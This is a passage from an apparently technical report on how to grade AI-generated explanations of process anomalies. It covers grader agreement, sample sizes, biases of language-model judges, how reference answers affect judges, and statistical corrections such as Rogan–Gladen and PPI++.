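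When a question is unclear, graders disagree about one particular kind of case. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether explanations of unusual days in students' activity, sleep and mood data made claims that went beyond the evidence. Two of the researchers graded 100 explanations using 16 yes-or-no questions, which let them see where they disagreed. They agreed on 86.3 per cent of the individual answers, but on only 75.0 per cent of the verdicts on whether an explanation went too far at all, since one different answer can change the verdict. The questions about missing data and overconfidence were among those that needed further discussion. For process anomalies, graders are likely to disagree in a similar way about explanations that name the right activity but not where it belongs. The remedy is to write a rule for such cases and grade them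 again.

Judges still disagree about some explanations after comparing their reasons. For example, judges of the trace with four payments may make different assumptions about how many payments the process allows. A majority vote would hide such disagreements, so the scorer can instead report the share of explanations that every judge accepts and the share that at least one accepts. In the set with many wrong explanations, these shares are 70 and 85 per cent.

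### How many explanations to grade

Suppose one system explains 75 per cent of traces correctly and another 85 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of explanations to grade per system is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.75)² = 247

| Design | Explanations per system |
|---|---|
| Each system explains different traces | about 250 |
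| Both explain the same traces, and both are right or both wrong on 80% of them | about 150 |
| Different traces, and the judges accept 20% of wrong explanations and reject 5% of correct ones | about 440 |

Using the same traces for both systems reduces the amount of judging needed, because differences in difficulty between traces cancel out. Judges' mistakes increase it, because they narrow the measured gap between the systems, here from 10 points to 7.5.

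With 200 graded explanations per system, each result has a margin of error of 5 to 6 percentage points, but the difference between two systems is more uncertain. If they differ by 10 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 points. With 25 explanations, the number of incidents in Ahmed and colleagues' interviews, a result of 75 per cent would have a margin of error of 17 points.

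Adding judges doesn't make up for having too few explanations. Fahland and colleagues analysed responses from 47 people, but they covered only six GPT-4 explanations, two for each process. The ratings are informative about those six, but much less so about GPT-4's explanations in general.

### Fluent wording and trust

The engineers in Ahmed and colleagues' study graded readability separately from correctness, so we can see whether clear wording hid wrong answers. The table gives their average grades for root causes. The ROUGE-L scores are averages over 2,621 incidents.

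| Model | ROUGE-L | Correctness (1 to 5) | Readability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 12.83 | 1.56 | 3.56 |
| CodeBERT | 10.17 | 1.72 | 3.68 |
| Curie | 9.04 | 2.40 | 3.08 |
| Codex | 8.98 | 2.40 | 3.52 |
| Davinci | 8.53 | 2.88 | 3.56 |
| Code-davinci-002 | 11.43 | 2.56 | 3.80 |

The suggestions from RoBERTa, a small older model, and Davinci, a version of GPT-3, are equally readable, but the engineers rated Davinci's far more correct. The engineers evidently didn't accept RoBERTa's suggestions just for reading well. RoBERTa produced only 160 different root causes for the 2,621 incidents, many of them too general to help, yet ROUGE-L ranks it first and Davinci last.

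The comparison with RoBERTa is not quite fair, because the engineers could pick the best of five suggestions from each of the four OpenAI models but saw only one from RoBERTa and one from CodeBERT. Among the OpenAI models, which the engineers graded in the same way, Davinci still has the lowest ROUGE-L and the highest correctness, though the gaps are small for a sample of 25 incidents. Correlations between the overlap measures and the engineers' grades ranged from −0.42 to +0.62 across the models and grades. Ahmed and colleagues consider the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

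The engineers already knew the true causes, so they were harder to mislead than most judges. Porbeck and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can contain subtle mistakes. To guard against this, the scorer can have judges extract the claim, for example "E too early, belongs after D", and check it against the trace before they rate the wording.

Judges' opinions of the tool can also affect their ratings. In Fahland and colleagues' study, trust in GPT-4 had a significant effect on the fidelity ratings for all three processes, with effect sizes (roughly, the share of variation explained) of 0.29 for pizza delivery, 0.11 for parking fines and 0.54 for loans. It is unclear whether trust raised the ratings, because participants answered the trust questions after reading the explanation, and a good explanation may itself create trust. Hiding which system wrote an explanation removes much of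 the influence of trust.

### Reducing the cost

If grading an explanation takes two minutes, two judges need about 33 hours in total to grade 250 explanations from each of two systems. If the second judge grades only 100 of the 500, the total falls to 20 hours. Ahmed and colleagues' interviews took 20 to 30 minutes each, or roughly 8 to 12 hours of engineers' time for 25 incidents.

Experts are also hard to find. Lauer and colleagues note that few people know both a business field and the notation for process models. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Process Model Comprehension* used six experts recruited through the researchers' professional networks, and everyone invited took part. Judges who know the researchers may grade generously, which is another reason to hide the system's name and mix in false explanations.

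For simulated anomalies, the repair test can settle most questions of correctness, so people only need to grade usefulness and any explanations that make no checkable claim. For real logs, experts can write the rules and decide the disputed cases while trained annotators grade the rest.

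## Using a language model as the judge

A language model can grade thousands of explanations, however they are worded, for much less than human graders would cost. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a language model judge agreed with human graders far more closely than ROUGE did. Whether such a judge accepts a valid alternative explanation depends largely on what its prompt includes.

### What the judge gets to read

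Suppose the stored reference for the equipment trace blames 'Procure work equipment', and the explanation correctly blames 'Select necessary work equipment' instead.

| What the judge reads besides the explanation | When the correct explanation passes |
|---|---|
| The trace | If the activity names make the right order obvious |
| The trace and the process model | If the judge compares the two orders correctly |
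| One reference | If the judge works out that both statements require the same order |
| Several references | If somebody has listed this explanation, or one that means the same |
| A checklist, the trace and the process model | If the questions allow any correct cause |

A judge with one reference can repeat ROUGE's mistake. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a prompt that tells the judge to pick whichever of two answers is more similar to the reference. This judge would treat "bought" and "procured" as the same, but would still prefer an answer that blames the same activity as the reference. A prompt that asks only whether the answer agrees with the reference is less strict, so a good judge could accept the statement about 'Select'. Like an entailment model, though, it would have no grounds to accept "C and D are too late" when the reference is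 "E is too early".

Giving the judge the trace as well may not be enough. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a judge look for errors in 632 news-summary sentences, about half of which people had marked as wrong, varying only what the judge read.

| What the judge read besides the summary | Wrong sentences it flagged | Correct sentences it flagged |
|---|---|---|
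| Nothing | 93% | 80% |
| The article | 84% | 31% |
| One human-written reference summary | 95% | 85% |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% |

Giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article more than doubled its false accusations. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the reference being one of many acceptable summaries, so a true sentence about a point the reference omits looks unsupported. On questions with a single correct answer, the reference helped. The judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on wrong and on correct answers) was 0.92 with the reference and 0.85 with the background facts. The summary result comes from one judge and one collection of texts, but it is relevant to explanations of process anomalies because several of those can also be right.

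### When the reference is wrong

A judge may also ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct references in four sets of factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against them, so an answer that matched the wrong reference should have passed. On science questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, no better than guessing. It often rejected answers that matched the reference but contradicted what it had learned in training. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss from 49 points to 34.

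GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points on the science questions, but the version that reasons before answering lost only 14. Newer judges therefore probably follow a reference more closely, which is good when the reference is complete but leads them to reject valid alternatives more consistently when it isn't.

A judge that departs from the reference sometimes gets the better result. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), researchers checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and counted one error. The judge had accepted a correct answer to the ambiguous question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", but the reference was based on a different reading. The researchers found the accepted answer hard to fault. However, a judge that relies on its own knowledge could also reject a true explanation because it doesn't match how most companies work.

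### An instruction for the equipment example

The following instruction uses no reference. It gives the judge both orders and asks about the claim.

> The process must run in this order: 'Add personal data ...

A program then combines the answers, marking the explanation correct if all four are yes and partly correct if only the third is no. For example, "'Procure work equipment' came too early" is partly correct because it doesn't say where the activity belongs.

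The judge should answer yes to all four questions for both true template statements and for "The company bought the equipment before deciding what it needed", which has a ROUGE-2 of 0. The statement that 'Add personal data' came too early fails the first question, and the two statements that recommend the existing order fail the second. The answer that contains the whole reference and then contradicts it fails the fourth, although it had a perfect ROUGE recall. A scorer can test the judge on these sentences before grading anything else.

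Kumar and colleagues' results support two features of this instruction. Telling the judge what counts as an error removed more false complaints than anything else they tried. Making the judge cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint also reduced them, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

Yes-or-no questions also avoid the false precision of long scales. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. When compared with human scores, its grades fell into only three distinct groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10.

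### How judges have done on explanations

Porbeck and colleagues compared language-model judges with people on explanations of software failures. The study used eight faults with three explanations each. Twelve people, mostly computer science graduate students, marked all 24 explanations pass or fail on four criteria, and they were given a short description of the true cause. Three language models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) graded the same explanations.

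| Criterion | Judges' average agreement with people | Agreement if a judge passed everything |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86% | 91% |
| Explains the cause clearly | 74% | 78% |
| Gives usable next steps | 88% | 90% |
| Is brief | 58% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that judges can reliably replace people on the first three criteria. The last column, calculated from the share of explanations that people passed, weakens that conclusion. People passed most of the explanations, so a judge that passed every one would have agreed with them at least as often as the actual judges did. On brevity, people passed 58 per cent of the explanations and the judges passed 90 per cent.

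The judges' grades did carry some information about how useful an explanation was. Porbeck and colleagues gave the explanations to a model that tried to fix the fault. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had three kinds of evidence to work from, explanations in the top quarter by total score led to a working fix 89 per cent of the time, and those in the bottom quarter 34 per cent. Without an explanation, the figure was 50 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because some faults are easier both to explain and to fix.

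*Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction* is closer to DABL in subject. Llama 3.3 70B wrote descriptions from process models built from part of the event log, and a second instance scored them against the process model built from the full log. The average score rose from under 5 out of 10 with 10 events to about 8 with 100,000. Nobody compared the scores with human ratings, and the paper treats them as useful only for comparison.

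The scores are noisy even when used only for comparison. For one log with 1,000 events, the five scores ranged from 5.3 to 7.8, while the average for that log rose by only 0.1 between 100 and 1,000 events. The scoring guide also gives 1 to 3 points both to descriptions that leave out major elements and to those with false information, so a low score doesn't show which problem a description has.

Zhu and colleagues used a checklist without a reference because nobody knew why the students in their data had unusual days. For each of 14,922 explanations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the explanation, the sensor data, and a list of what was missing, then answered the same 16 questions as the two researchers. This design would suit a real event log, where a judge can check whether the trace supports a claim even if the true cause is unknown. But the researchers compared their grades only with each other's,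 not with the judge's, so the judge's error rate is unknown.

Sivalingam and colleagues did measure this, using explanations they had built to be correct, partly correct or wrong. The judges saw the numerical data but no reference. The best of the six models, Qwen-3 8B, put 72 per cent of the 1,500 explanations in the right category. The worst got 29 per cent right, less than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Most of the six are small or old, so current leading models would probably do better. The paper calls this kind of grading reliable, which is generous given that the best judge was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

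The best results come from checklists with specific questions. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests AI agents on designing software specifications, two people and nine judge runs checked 28 answers against 852 criteria. A single judge run agreed with a person on 89.9 per cent of the criteria, and the two people agreed on 89.6 per cent. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 and 0.75 respectively, so the high agreement here doesn't come from passing everything.

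In *CXBENCH*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) graded traces of AI agents handling customer requests in fields such as banking and insurance. They used fixed rules to check the order of steps and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the wording against a checklist, for example whether the agent had made misleading promises. The judge accepted 23 of the 27 traces that an expert had passed and rejected 83 of the 93 that the expert had failed. Yu and colleagues had used the same traces to refine the judge's instructions, so its accuracy on new ones may be lower.

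### Length, formatting and other biases

A judge can favour an explanation for reasons unrelated to its content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a judge picked one version than the other.

| Difference between the two answers | Judges' preference |
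|---|---|
| One has markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points | 10 to 76 points towards the formatted one |
| One is about 2.8 times as long | From 12 points towards the shorter to 44 towards the longer |
| None, only the order | At most 4 points |

People prefer formatted answers less strongly than most of the judges do. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, which scored the process descriptions, had the strongest preference for length. A fuller process model probably produces a longer description, so length may explain part of the rise in those scores.

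Answer order mattered little in Soumik's test, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that it still affects some judges that read both images and text. These judges also favoured longer answers and their own output. Asking a judge to grade brevity directly may not help. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated at 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

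These biases matter most when a scorer compares DABL's plain sentences with a chatbot's formatted paragraphs. To reduce them, the scorer can remove the formatting first, use a judge from a different developer than the systems under test, and run each side-by-side comparison in both orders. Soumik combined both orders with a scoring guide and step-by-step reasoning, and counted a tie when the two verdicts differed. This raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the best configuration agreed with people on only 71 per cent of pairs.

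### Correcting the judge's overall figure

Even an unbiased judge makes mistakes, and the share of explanations it accepts is then usually not the share that is correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

corrected share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

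Sensitivity is the share of correct explanations that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong ones that it rejects. The scorer estimates both from a random sample that people have graded without seeing the judge's verdicts.

Suppose a judge accepts 78 per cent of 13,694 explanations, the size of DABL's main test set. People grade 200 of them, with this result:

| | Correct according to people | Wrong according to people |
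|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 144 | 8 |
| Judge rejects | 16 | 32 |

Sensitivity is 144/160, or 0.90, and specificity is 32/40, or 0.80. The corrected share is (0.78 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.83.

The uncorrected figure is too low here because most explanations are correct, so the judge wrongly rejects more of them than it wrongly accepts. With these error rates, it would score any system that is right less than 67 per cent of the time too high. A system that is right half the time would get 55 per cent. The judge's mistakes therefore narrow the gaps between systems' scores, as people's mistakes do.

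The correction has a price, because the two error rates are themselves estimates. People's grades for the 200 explanations also give an estimate on their own. Another method, PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares with the Rogan–Gladen formula, starts from those grades and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = correct share in the sample + λ × (accepted share overall − accepted share in the sample)

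The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's, and here it is about 0.6. The judge accepted 76 per cent of the sample, so the estimate is 0.80 + 0.6 × (0.78 − 0.76), or 0.81.

| Method | Estimated share correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 78% | 77% to 79% |
| 200 human grades alone | 80% | 74% to 86% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 83% | 76% to 90% |
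| PPI++ | 81% | 77% to 85% |

The uncorrected judge has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. For a single system with this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a wider interval than the human grades alone. PPI++ does best because it uses both the human grades and the judge's grades.

Unlike PPI++, the Rogan–Gladen formula lets a scorer reuse the judge's two error rates for other systems, but this works only if the rates are the same for all of them. Suppose a judge with one reference rejects 40 per cent of mirror statements, 5 per cent of correct explanations that match the reference, and 90 per cent of wrong ones. In the earlier ranking example, System A was right on 90 per cent of traces, mostly with mirror statements, and System B on 80 per cent, mostly with explanations that matched the reference. The judge accepts 58 per cent of A's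 explanations and 75 per cent of B's. Correcting A's figure with the error rates measured on B gives 59 per cent, far from the true 90. Each system therefore needs its own sample if the systems differ in the kind of explanation they tend to give.

Researchers don't always check whether a judge's error rates carry over to all the data it scores. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. It had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97 on 164 hand-checked pairs, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. None of the hand-checked pairs consisted of two human-written comments, so the researchers call their assumption that the rates carry over to such pairs plausible but untested.

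The correction doesn't work when the judge misses nearly every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one batch the judge reported no failures, so the formula had nothing to scale up. Only human grades could show how many failures there were.

### When a judge beats ROUGE, and when rules beat both

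A language model judge is better than ROUGE at scoring free-form explanations if it is given the trace and the process rules, and if someone has measured its error rates. It can also grade clarity. If it is given only a single reference and no trace, it may be little better than ROUGE at recognising a correct cause that differs from the one in the reference.

A judge can also be useful alongside ROUGE. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026), a model read answers with low automatic scores and named the main problem in each. For a set of questions about dates, the model's most common finding (29 cases) was that the answer was correct but the scoring program had marked it wrong, because the program expected only the letter of the right option and the answer also gave the date. A judge given the process model could read DABL's low-scoring explanations and pick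 out likely valid alternatives for people to confirm. Confirmation matters because the strongest models in the study named the same problem as a human annotator in only about two thirds of cases.

When a trusted process model exists and a program can extract the claim, the repair test is better than both. It gives the same verdict every time, takes almost no compute, and always detects a swap of "early" and "late". A judge could match it only by working out the corrected order without a mistake.

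Many evaluations need both rules and a judge. In Yu and colleagues' test, 466 runs reached the right business result but broke a requirement on the way. Only the judge caught 329 of them, only the fixed rules caught 38, and both caught the other 99. For process explanations, the rules can determine whether the stated cause repairs the trace, and the judge can grade the prose around it.
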